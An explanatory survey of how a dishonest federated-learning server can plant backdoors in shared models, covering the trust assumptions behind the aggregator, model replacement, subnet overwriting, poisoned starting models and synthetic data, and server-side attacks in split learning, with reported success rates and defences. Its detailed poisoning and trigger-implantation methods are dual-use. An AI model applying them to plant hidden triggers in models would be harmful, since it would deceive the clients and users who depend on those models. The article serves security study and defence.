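# Backdoors planted by a dishonest aggregator in collaborative learning, and how defences depend on who is trusted

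## How an aggregator works and who must trust it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. A central server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it further on its own data and returns the updated model but not the data, and the server merges the results into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but private. It is now used beyond phones as well. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android and an Apple system behind Siri's speech recognition, but also hospitals that train together on their medical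 records and banks that train together to detect fraud.

The participants are the clients, and the central server is also the aggregator. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine what it does, and a client's update is the change it makes to them. Security researchers have mostly studied what happens when some clients are dishonest. They have studied the server less, although every version of the model passes through it.

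### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe, which McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. Before the first round the server fills in the starting parameters $w_0$. In round $t$ it picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each client then trains. It cuts its data into small batches, and for every batch $b$ it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the model's error:

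$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error on the batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of that error with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ sends its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server. The server takes a mean in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples, $n_k$:

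$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

where $n$ is the total for all clients in the round. The result goes out at the start of the next round, and so on, often for thousands of rounds.

Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 patient records, and after local training one particular parameter stands at 2, 4 and 5. The new value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4. The same rule has a second form, which starts from the old model and adds the weighted mean of the updates:

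$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w^k_{t+1} - w_t)$$

Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't generally produce a sensible model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two networks had different random starting points, but when they shared a starting point, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network did. So the method depends on every client beginning the round from the same model, which the server provides.

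### Backdoors, triggers and two measurements

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) built one into a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was racing stripes on cars. The model labelled cars with these stripes as birds but still recognised other pictures about as well as before. Some cars already have racing stripes, so nobody has to alter the photograph. Other attacks use a pattern of pixels that the attacker must add to the picture. In the same experiments, a word predictor learned to finish a particular sentence with a brand name chosen by the attacker.

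Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here the share of striped cars that it calls birds. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs both to be high, because a model that calls everything a bird has an attack success rate of 100% but performs so poorly on clean inputs that users would quickly notice.

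Interpreting the success rate also requires a baseline and knowledge of the test set. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried an older poisoning method with a pixel pattern, the rate stayed at 10%, which is only the baseline, because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures are birds, the attack's target class. For the striped cars, they tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs held out of training. A score near 100% on that test is good evidence that the backdoor exists, but weaker evidence that it works on striped cars in general.

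### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it, so many systems try to hide individual updates from the server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed at Google, in which each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number that one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say three clients hold 3, 5 and 9, and the secret numbers are 40 for the first and second client, 17 for the first and third, and 62 for the second and third. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, the second sends 5 − 40 + 62 = 27, and the third sends 9 − 17 − 62 = −70. When the server adds these up, the secret numbers cancel, leaving the true total of 17. The real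 protocol does this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed size so that each masked value looks completely random.

Phones can lose their connection, and a client that drops out would leave its masks in the sum. The clients therefore give one another encrypted shares of their secrets, so that those remaining can help the server remove an absent client's masks. But a server could then unmask a client by pretending it had dropped out. A second mask prevents this, provided that enough clients must cooperate to reveal any secret. The threshold is more than half of them if the server only observes, two thirds if it lies about who has dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. Bonawitz and colleagues knowingly left one weakness in place. Phones cannot communicate with each other directly, so their keys pass through the server, which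 can impersonate them if it cheats at this stage.

All of this protects the clients' data from the server, but it doesn't limit what the server does with the sum. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out, secure aggregation even removes a check, because nobody can inspect an odd-looking update or trace it to its sender.

### What the server controls

When McMahan and colleagues first described the method, they conceded that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required." Following a round from the server's side shows how much trust is required.

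The server supplies the starting model. In the original algorithm this is a set of random numbers, but when the clients adapt a large language model, the server gives them an already trained model and an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they train while the rest stays fixed. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a server that corrupts the adapter in advance so that it can reconstruct a large part of one client's training data from what the clients send back, even with secure aggregation switched on. The paper calls this a "privacy backdoor", but it uses the word to mean a channel through which data leak, with no trigger and no hidden behaviour in the finished model.

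The server also sets the training parameters, and its operator often writes the client software. Google, for instance, makes both the Gboard keyboard for Android and the server that coordinates its training. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's system design, says that for each task a phone receives the computation to run, criteria for selecting stored examples, instructions for batching them, and the number of passes to make over them. An honest client therefore carries out whatever the operator specifies.

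The server also chooses which clients take part in each round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, warns that participants have to trust it to choose fairly, because a dishonest server could fill the round with simulated devices or select devices it knows are already compromised. Adding simulated devices is practical. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning*, cite a research project in which Google's staff put 189 artificial devices into the live training of Gboard, alongside real users. If the server controls all but one of the clients in a round, secure aggregation doesn't hide the remaining client's update, because the server can subtract the values it already knows from the total.

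Next, the server computes the aggregate and sends out the result. Nothing in FedAvg makes it send the same result to everyone. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a server can use this to get around secure aggregation, which assumes that the server has no influence over what honest clients put in. Clients compute their updates from the model they receive, so the server can influence those updates by sending different models to different clients. If it sends every client except its target a model on which training produces an update of zero, the sum is the target's update. The attack is used to obtain data, but the server's freedom to send different models also matters for backdoors. Clients talk only to the server, and none of them can tell from the protocol alone whether the others got the same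 model.

The last power is the plainest. When training ends, the server releases the final model, and the clients install it.

### Degrees of dishonesty

Researchers classify dishonest servers by how far they stray from the protocol. The mildest kind, the honest-but-curious server, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who can store and study all the data on the server but cannot deploy new code there. Such an attacker can't plant a backdoor, because an honest-but-curious server by definition sends out the correct model.

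The other extreme is a server that deviates from the protocol in any way its position allows, including ways an attentive client might notice. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) describes this adversary as modifying, replaying or removing messages, and *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) also includes changes to the model's architecture.

The server that matters most for backdoors falls between the two. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call it "malicious yet protocol-compliant" in *When the Aggregator Cheats*. It broadcasts, collects and averages as it should, but it also picks the training configuration and keeps the updates it sees. It inserts the backdoor when it processes the averaged model before release.

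The label is a bit generous, because in FedAvg as originally written the new model is only the weighted mean, and a server that trains the mean further on its own data no longer follows the formula. It still complies with the exchange of messages. Every client sends and receives the right kind of thing at the right time, and only the content of a model with millions of parameters has changed. A client could not treat a departure from the plain mean as proof of foul play either, because honest servers also depart from it. Daly and colleagues describe production systems in which the server runs its own optimiser on the aggregate, or adds random noise to it so that the model reveals less about any one person.

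Boenisch and colleagues consider a related attacker, a server that is only "occasionally malicious". It behaves well in nearly all rounds, which makes the attack hard to notice and also produces a good model, as the operator presumably wants. They say it usually takes two or three employees to approve a change to a company's code, so a handful of colluding staff could carry out the attack. Zhu and colleagues imagine a cloud provider that takes money from an advertiser. An outsider who broke into the server would have the same powers as the colluding staff or the cloud provider.

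One reason this case has received so little study is that research on hostile servers grew out of concern for privacy. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, trace how that research moved from curious servers to ones that manipulate the model, always with the aim of extracting clients' data. Their own threat model assumes that clients trust the server and apply the parameters it sends without checking them. Research on backdoors has instead focused on clients as the attackers. A table of attacks in *Threats to Federated Learning* attributes data and model poisoning to participants, not servers. Six years later, P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that a server can manipulate the global model directly, but their overview of attacks lists targeted ones as coming only from participants. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning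 Life Cycle* (2024) states that most work assumes the server is trustworthy, though someone might hijack it.

### One client against one server

The convention is odd, given how much easier the server's job is. Take a round with ten clients of equal weight. One of them is an attacker who has prepared a model $X$, a copy of the current model $w$ with a backdoor in it, and wants $X$ to become the next shared model. Suppose training has nearly finished, so that the updates of the other nine are close to zero or cancel out. If the attacker submits some model $L$, the server computes

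$$w_{t+1} \approx w + \tfrac{1}{10}(L - w)$$

Submitting $X$ itself moves the shared model only a tenth of the way, and honest training soon wipes that out. To land exactly on $X$ the attacker has to submit

$$L = w + 10\,(X - w)$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in $w$ and 0.53 in $X$, the attacker sends 0.80, because nine clients at 0.50 and one at 0.80 average to 0.53. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. In their experiments the multiplier was 100 for both the image and the word task. On the image task, one attacker in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% with no loss of clean performance, though the success rate declined as honest clients went on training. When clients are weighted by dataset size, the multiplier depends on the attacker's share of the data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives this version, in which an attacker who holds one percent of the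 round's examples needs a multiplier of 100.

So a dishonest client faces several obstacles. The server has to select it. It has to know the multiplier, or find it by trial over several rounds. The other updates have to be small, which is why the attack works best late in training. And its own update is ten or a hundred times too large, which any server that looks at single updates could notice; rules for robust aggregation, which limit the influence of a minority of bad updates, exploit this. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues answered with a training method that keeps the malicious model close to what the server would regard as normal.)

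A dishonest server sends $X$ directly. It does not need to multiply an update to outweigh the others, however many clients take part and however large their updates are, because it can ignore them. It does not have to wait for its turn, and a filter cannot stop it, because the filter runs on the server. It can average honestly for a thousand rounds and send $X$ after the last one, when no honest training will follow to weaken the backdoor.

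The client's one advantage is that it has real data of the right kind. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker trained on 640 ordinary images, the same number as each other client had, along with the images containing the trigger. The server in Zhu and colleagues' threat model has no access to client data, yet its $X$ must do as well on clean inputs as the model that the clients trained together. The server therefore has to work to make a good $X$, though it can send it to everyone with no effort.

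### Where the trust can go

By default, participants place all their trust in the server. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that systems then in use offered little means of verifying what the server computes. Daly, Xiao and colleagues write that in Google's older system, a phone's owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what ran on the server.

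Other arrangements shift the trust to someone or something else. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists three that engineers have used to keep individual updates from the service provider: groups of honest devices, several aggregators that do not collude (cooperate in secret), and processors with protected memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. *Advances and Open Problems* adds two techniques for showing that the right computation was run. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else about them. In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement about which program it is running in protected memory. The last option is for each client to protect itself. For privacy, Boenisch and colleagues advise people who do not trust the server to add their own noise to their updates or stay out.

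Most of these ideas come from work on privacy, and keeping data from the server does not necessarily stop the server from changing the model. Secure aggregation among honest clients is the clearest example, because the server can still release any model it chooses. A client needs the assumptions below to believe that the model it receives is the one that training produced. These placements of trust can be combined so that an attack succeeds only if two of them fail.

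| Who or what a client trusts | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The server | The operator, its staff and anyone else with access to the machines follow the protocol and release the model that came out of it. |
| A majority of clients | Most clients in a round are real, independent and honest, they can check or compute the result themselves, and the server cannot fill the round with its own devices. |
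| At least one of several servers | The servers do not all collude, and the honest one is in a position to expose or block a wrong result. |
| A proof system with a public record | The cryptography holds, the proof covers everything that happens to the model before release, and all clients check the same record. |
| A hardware maker | The processor protects its memory and signs only true statements, and someone has examined the program it runs. |
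| Each client alone | A client can find or remove a backdoor with its own data, skill and computing power. |

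## Experiments in which the server backdoors a classifier

A dishonest server has to plant its backdoor without the clients' data. Since 2023 researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on classifiers, which sort pictures or texts into fixed classes. In some experiments the server overwrites a small part of the averaged model. In others it introduces the backdoor through the starting model or through example data that it hands out. In split learning, a relative of federated learning, the server permanently holds some of the model's layers and can tamper with those too.

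### Overwriting part of the averaged model

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced *DABS*, to their knowledge the first backdoor attack by a server in federated learning. The name stands for "data-agnostic backdoor attack at the server", where "data-agnostic" means that the server needs no information about the clients' data.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with many units that compute in parallel. In DABS, the server picks one unit at random in each layer and treats the resulting chain as a small network, the subnet. It trains the subnet separately to react to the trigger, then writes the subnet's parameters over the old ones in the averaged model. Other researchers had already developed this technique, called subnet replacement, to tamper with finished models. It changes very little of the network, because the subnet uses only one unit per layer, and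 each convolutional layer in VGG-16, the image classifier that Sun and colleagues attacked, has between 64 and 512.

The subnet outputs a single number, and the server trains it to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\; [\hat f(\hat w; x) - 0]^2 + \lambda\,[\hat f(\hat w; T(x)) - a]^2$$

Here $x$ is a public picture, $T(x)$ is that picture with the trigger added, $\hat f$ is the subnet's output and $\hat w$ its parameters. The term with the 0 penalises any response to an ordinary picture, and the other term penalises outputs on triggered pictures that miss $a$, a large positive number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the triggered pictures count relative to the ordinary ones. The formula contains no labels, so the server can use almost any pictures.

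The subnet's output feeds into the score of the attacker's target class. Suppose the target class is "bird", a picture of a frog scores 9 for "frog" and 2 for "bird", and $a$ is 20. Without the trigger, the subnet adds roughly 0 to the bird score, and the model still answers "frog". With the trigger, it raises the bird score to about 22, so the model answers "bird". The other units work as before, so clean performance barely changes.

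Sun and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 pictures each, ten of whom trained in each round. They ran everything once with IID (independent and identically distributed) data, where each client had a random mixture of all ten classes, and once with non-IID data, where each client had at most two classes. The server behaved honestly until the model had more or less stopped improving, around round 50 for IID data and round 100 for non-IID data. From then on, it wrote the subnet into the model every ten rounds. It had trained the subnet on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

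For comparison, they tried two attacks in which one malicious client took part in every round. In one it mislabelled triggered pictures in its own data, and in the other it overwrote the subnet in the model it uploaded. They also tried a server that replaced the subnet only once, at the end. With a white patch as the trigger, the final results were as follows, with accuracy losses in percentage points:

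| Attacker | Success, mixed data | Accuracy lost, mixed data | Success, skewed data | Accuracy lost, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client that poisons its own data | 100% | 1.75 | 0.02% | 5.98 |
| Client that overwrites the subnet | 99.92% | 0.93 | 84.08% | 3.28 |
| Server, one replacement at the end | 96.84% | 3.29 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Server, replacement every ten rounds (DABS) | 100% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.17 |

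When the trigger was a logo instead of a white patch, the client attackers' success rates were only 9% to 13%, while DABS stayed above 99.7%. Adding more malicious clients did not help, because it damaged the model's accuracy and their success rates still varied widely.

The server's attack clearly outperforms the client attacks, but the comparison is slightly uneven. Sun and colleagues do not describe scaling up the malicious client's update, the step that makes model replacement by clients so effective. The table also gives values from the end of training, and the client attacks fluctuated strongly from round to round, so the 0.02% partly reflects when the measurement was taken. The difference between 0.17 and 0.28 points is 11 of the 10,000 test pictures, in a setting where accuracy fluctuates anyway.

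On mixed data, a single replacement after the last round reduced accuracy by 3.29 points with the white patch and 7.85 with the logo, compared with 0.42 and 0.26 for repeated replacement. Sun and colleagues call the loss from the single replacement unacceptable but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that the overwritten units had been helping the model classify correctly. If the clients train for ten more rounds after a replacement, other units can take over that function, so the next replacement does little damage. A replacement after the last round leaves no time for this recovery. This can't be the full explanation, though, because on skewed data the single replacement reduced accuracy by only 0.28 and 0.54 points.

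Sun and colleagues also conclude that DABS is difficult to detect, but they did not test it against any detector or defence. Their evidence is that accuracy hardly changes, which would reassure a client that checks only accuracy. A client that compared successive versions of the model might notice the attack, since one unit per layer changes abruptly every ten rounds. They also did not test how much the public images can differ from the model's training data. Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain small colour photographs of everyday things, and a server attacking a model for X-rays would face a wider gap between the two datasets.

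### A backdoor in the starting model

The server can also plant the backdoor before the clients begin training. Many projects have too little data to train well from scratch, so the server first uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose system such as GPT-4, to generate thousands of synthetic examples. The server trains a small classifier on them and sends it to the clients as the starting model. If some of the examples contain a trigger and the wrong label, the classifier learns the backdoor along with the task.

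*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a scenario in which someone has hidden instructions in the foundation model and the server unknowingly passes the result on to clients. A dishonest server could write the instructions itself, and the clients would receive the same model. A client that trusts the server's honesty therefore also has to trust the server's suppliers.

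GPT-4 wrote film reviews and news items, and the image generator DALL-E drew pictures. Each task had 10,000 examples, 20% of them poisoned. In the reviews, the trigger was the meaningless word "cf", which changed the label of positive reviews to negative. In the news items, it was a sentence about having watched a 3D film. In the pictures, dogs playing with a tennis ball were labelled as cats. The clients then trained honestly on real data for 50 rounds. There were either 100 clients, 15 of whom took part in each round, or ten clients who took part in every round.

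The backdoor persisted to the end, when it worked on 94% to 99.8% of triggered texts and 74% to 79% of triggered pictures. Clean accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point at worst on texts and by about four points on pictures, from 69% to 65% with mixed data and from 56% to 52% with skewed data. The figures for reviews overstate the attack's effect, because there are only two classes and a model without a backdoor already classified between 11% and 42% of triggered reviews as negative. The attack still raised that share by more than 50 percentage points in every setting.

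Li and colleagues compared the poisoned starting model with a single malicious client that did not scale up its updates. Among 100 clients, the malicious client's backdoor worked 64% to 66% of the time on reviews and about 7% on news. Among ten clients, it worked as well as the starting model's, at least 98.5% of the time on both. The starting model therefore has an advantage when there are many clients, because every client begins with the backdoor and the attacker does not have to wait for a malicious client to be selected.

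Honest training doesn't remove the backdoor because the clients' examples don't contain the trigger. Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to its effect on the error on those examples, so a parameter that matters only when the trigger is present stays nearly unchanged. The parameters that represent the word "cf" are an extreme case, because no ordinary review uses them. It also helps the attacker that the classifier is already fairly accurate when the clients start training, so their training takes smaller steps and finishes sooner.

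This protection is incomplete. Most parameters contribute to both the backdoor and ordinary classification, so the backdoor can wear off as the clients adjust those parameters for their own data. Li and colleagues saw the backdoor weaken slightly over the 50 rounds.

Filters for unusual updates detect nothing, for a simple reason. Write the poisoned starting model as $w_0 = v + b$, where $v$ is the model that clean data would have produced and $b$ is the change due to the poison. Client $k$ trains honestly, arrives at $w^k$, and sends the update

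$$u_k = w^k - w_0$$

If client $k$'s training leaves the backdoor $b$ intact, its model $w^k$ still contains $b$. Subtracting $w_0$ then removes $b from the update, leaving only ordinary learning. A filter that compares clients with each other finds no outlier, because they are all honest and started from the same model. The server then adds the mean update to $w_0$, and the next model contains $b$ again. Li and colleagues argued this but did not run any filter in the 2023 experiments.

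### Poisoned data in every round

A server that supplies data throughout training can refresh the backdoor as it fades. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied a form of federated learning in which every client has a different kind of model. Averaging parameters is then impossible, so the clients exchange predictions. All of them receive the same public dataset, train on it, and then train on their private data. After that, each client reports the scores that its model gives to every public example. The server averages them,

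$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i(x)$$

and each client trains its model to match the average. This is knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

If the public data contain triggered examples, averaging the clients' scores helps the attacker. Suppose a triggered picture shows a truck and the target class is "aeroplane". Two clients' models still have a strong backdoor and give "aeroplane" scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Honest training has weakened the backdoor in a third client's model, which gives a score of 0.4. The average is 0.7, so the third client trains its model back towards the wrong answer. In effect, each client relearns the backdoor from the others, though all of them are honest.

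On CIFAR-10 with skewed data, this attack succeeded on 84% of triggered pictures with 50 clients and 87% with five, and clean accuracy fell by about five points in both cases. Success was still about 75% when only 5% of the public examples contained the trigger. Results on text were less consistent. With five clients and skewed data, the attack succeeded 64% of the time on film reviews but only 20% on news. A single malicious client did better on both, with 74% and 42%. The paper does not explain the weak result on news or test any defence.

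*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024, revised 2025) combines the two earlier attacks. The server pre-trains the starting model on poisoned synthetic data, and in every round, after averaging the clients' models, it trains the averaged model further on the same data. The attack's success rate on images was between 82% and 96%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about three points. Li, Wu and Wang also strengthened the rival client attack by multiplying the attacker's updates, but its success rate stayed below 9% with many clients and below 64% with few.

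Their most informative experiment compared poisoning the starting model, the later training, or both, with ten clients and evenly mixed CIFAR-10 pictures. When both were poisoned, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% throughout. When only the later training was poisoned, the backdoor took 40 rounds to become equally strong. When only the starting model was poisoned, the attack worked well at first, but its success rate fell to about 10% by the end, not far above the 2% measured without an attack.

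This appears to contradict the 2023 finding that poison in the starting model survives 50 rounds, but the experiments differed. In the earlier picture experiment, only 15 of 100 clients trained in each round, each with a small share of the data. In the later one, all ten clients trained in every round, each with ten times as much data, and the server added further training on clean synthetic pictures, so the backdoor had to survive much more honest training. The triggers also differed: one was a tennis ball and the other a small pattern of pixels. Poison in the starting model is therefore dangerous but not permanent, and how long it lasts depends on how much clean training follows.

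Li and colleagues also tested seven defences against the combined attack. Under Krum, a rule that keeps only the client model closest to its neighbours, and three similar filters for suspicious updates, the backdoor still worked on 65% to 96% of triggered pictures. Limiting the size of updates, with or without added noise, did better in a few settings, where the success rate fell as low as about 44%. On news texts, noise cut the success rate to between 39% and 51% but lowered accuracy on clean texts by 9 to 17 points. Pruning, in which clients use their own data to find and remove units that clean inputs never activate, was the strongest defence overall, but the backdoor still worked on at least 62% of triggered pictures and 38% of triggered news items.

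The timing of these defences explains part of the result. The filters act on what the clients send, before the server does its own training on poisoned data. Even if a filter produced a perfectly clean average, the server would then put the backdoor back. Pruning had an advantage because it took place after the last round, when nothing could restore what it removed. All seven defences also ran as intended, which is realistic if the server is only the victim of a bad supplier, but a server that meant to plant the backdoor could leave them out.

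### Split learning, where the server keeps part of the model

Split learning divides a neural network at a chosen layer. The client holds the layers before the cut and the server holds the rest. The client runs its images through its layers and sends the resulting activations to the server. The server completes the calculation, computes the error, and returns the gradient, which shows how the activations would have to change to reduce that error. The client uses the gradient to adjust its own layers. This arrangement suits clients with a lot of data but little computing power. *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024) gives the example of a financial institution that relies on a company's cloud server.

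In the basic version, the clients send their labels to the server as well. In a U-shaped version, the clients also keep the last few layers, so the server has only the middle of the network and the labels never leave the clients.

This arrangement lets a server that wants a backdoor freely change its own layers, which usually make up most of the model. But the trigger is a pattern in the picture, and the picture enters through layers the server never sees. The backdoor can respond only if the activations still contain some trace of the trigger. Even if the server takes part in predictions after training, and can therefore return any answer it wants, it still has to recognise the triggered pictures from those activations.

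#### The early failures

In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) tried to train the clients' layers to pass on the trigger. They favoured the attacker by giving the server the labels, the design of the clients' layers, and as much data as any client had, from the same source. The trigger was a large block of 8 by 8 random pixels, and half of the attacker's images contained it.

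In one attack the server ran a fake client with poisoned pictures alongside the real ones. It blended the two errors,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{honest}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

and sent gradients of the blend to both. With $\alpha$ at 0.04, the lowest value tried, the poisoned pictures had 24 times the weight of the honest ones. The other attack used an autoencoder, a small network that converts one set of activations into another. The server placed it at the cut, where it turned activations from clean pictures into an imitation of what a client with poisoned pictures would have sent.

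The autoencoder's success rate was close to zero in almost every experiment. The fake client worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with success rates of up to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, and on CIFAR-10, its best results were just under 79%, and most were far lower. The better results came mainly from the shallowest cut, where the client has only one layer or block. With the LeNet network, the fake client exceeded 90% on MNIST in some runs at either of the two shallower cuts, but failed completely at the third.

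Tajalli and colleagues explained this with the chain rule. For a simplified network with one unit per layer, the slope of the error with respect to a client's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w^{(i)}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a^{(i)}} \cdot \sigma'(z^{(i)}) \cdot a^{(i-1)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$, $z^{(i)}$ is the value before the activation function $\sigma$, and $a^{(i-1)}$ is the output of the layer below. At the cut, the server controls only the factor $\partial L/\partial a^{(i)}$, while $a^{(i-1)}$ comes from the client's clean picture. To make the client learn as if the picture had contained the trigger, the server would have to multiply its gradient by the ratio of the triggered value of $a^{(i-1)}$ to its clean value. If $a^{(i-1)}$ is 0.2 on the clean picture and would be 0.8 with the trigger, the factor is 4. The layer below needs a different factor,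 and so on down to the picture itself, which the server does not have.

Tajalli and colleagues suggested that the attack succeeded on digits because MNIST pictures are so simple. The clients' few early layers preserve the trigger without having learned anything about it, and the server's poisoned layers can then pick it up. To check, they repeated the attack on handwritten letters, which resemble the digits, and got almost the same result. Cutting Fashion-MNIST down to five classes did not make the attack work there, and training on fewer digits did not weaken it on MNIST. The size of the trigger mattered a lot. With a block of 4 by 4 pixels, the success rate on MNIST was 30% at best.

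They concluded that split learning is highly resistant to backdoors planted by the server. That was reasonable given their experiments, but within a year or so two groups reported much more successful attacks.

#### Steering the client through its gradients

In 2024, Yu, Zeng and colleagues published an attack called SFI ("steal, finetune, implant") in *Chronic Poisoning*. The server again receives the labels, but it does not know the design of the clients' layers and has only 500 to 2,500 pictures similar to the clients' own. During normal training, it builds a shadow model as a substitute for the clients' layers and trains it to process both clean and triggered pictures. A small classifier, which learns to tell the two kinds of picture apart, makes the shadow model more sensitive to the trigger. The server then fine-tunes the shadow model and its own layers together.

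Up to this point the clients' layers have no backdoor. In the last stage the server trains a discriminator network to distinguish the shadow model's activations from the clients'. The gradients the server sends back now push the clients' layers towards outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish from the shadow model's, while the ordinary classification error keeps those layers useful for the real task. Yu and colleagues gradually steered the clients' layers towards a model that already had the desired behaviour, so they did not need an exact copy of a poisoned training step, which the chain-rule argument rules out.

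Yu and colleagues tested two cuts in ResNet-18, one before and one after its first block of layers. At the deeper cut, the attack's success rate was 92.8% on MNIST, 97.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.8% on CIFAR-10. At the shallower cut, the rate was lower on all three datasets, the reverse of what Tajalli and colleagues had found. The attack changes the clients' layers, and Yu and colleagues argue that the extra block gives those layers more room to encode the trigger.

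The attack lowered clean accuracy by about five points at the deeper cut, for example from 93.9% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10. Clients who had trained a similar model before might find that drop suspicious. The attack's success rate also varied with the original and target classes, and was as low as 52% for some pairs on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible to clients, but they did not test it against detectors, even though they cite two that catch a related privacy attack by examining the server's gradients.

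#### Leaving the client alone

In *Dullahan*, Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead left the clients' layers alone. Their server follows the protocol and returns correct gradients throughout training, and edits its own layers only afterwards. They chose the U-shaped version, in which the server has no labels.

To learn how the trigger appears in the activations, the server first trains a surrogate of the client's first layers on its own pictures, about a tenth as many as the client has. It trains the surrogate until its outputs resemble the activations the server had recorded during training. The server then runs each picture through the surrogate with and without the trigger and finds which positions in the activations change most. In the main experiments it kept 50 positions.

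The server also needs a substitute for the missing labels, and it uses the clusters that its layers' outputs form, roughly one per class. It finds the cluster for its target class by running all of its pictures of that class through the surrogate and then through its own layers. It then fine-tunes its layers to make activations with the trigger's trace produce the centre of that cluster, while keeping the outputs for the recorded activations from ordinary pictures the same as before. The client's last layers, which the server has not changed, then give pictures with the trigger the wrong label.

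Across three networks and three datasets, the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of triggered pictures. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.18 points and rose slightly in two cases. The backdoor worked even though the surrogate was far from perfect. When Pu and colleagues connected the surrogate to the trained server layers in one test, the combined model had 55% accuracy, against 81% for the original. If the server did not know the design of the client's layers, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was about 70% to 75% for two of the networks, and accuracy fell by up to three points. Moving the cut between the client's and server's layers made little difference.

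With one network on MNIST, the attack's success rate ranged from 60.5% to 99.7% depending on how many positions the server used, and using more positions did not always raise it. Pu and colleagues tested only one defence, adding random noise to the client's training images. This reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 7 points, and the attack still succeeded 68.5% to 86.5% of the time. Because the server behaves properly during training, a client cannot detect the attack by checking gradients. Pu and colleagues recommend that clients examine the server's layers after training, which is possible only if the server shares them.

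#### Why the results disagree

| | Tajalli and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Server has them | Server has them | Client keeps them |
| Server's own pictures (CIFAR-10) | 6,250 to 25,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Design of the client's layers | Known | Unknown | Known in the main tests |
| What the server manipulates | Training errors and activations | Gradients, and its own layers | Its own layers, after training |
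| Effect of a deeper cut | Attack usually fails | Slightly higher success | Little effect |
| Best success on CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Differences in access do not explain the disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists full knowledge of the client's design and data distribution as notably strengthening backdoor attacks. Tajalli and colleagues gave their server that knowledge, and more data than the later attackers had, but it mostly failed, whereas Pu and colleagues' server succeeded without labels. The trigger does not explain the disagreement either, because Dullahan's was only 4 by 4 pixels, the size that had brought the earlier attack down to 30% on digits.

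The effect of the cut layer depends on the attack method. If the server relies on the trigger happening to survive the client's layers, each additional layer makes the attack less likely to succeed. SFI makes the client's layers learn the trigger, so additional layers can help the attack. Dullahan measures how those layers change the trigger and adapts to the changes, so the number of layers matters less.

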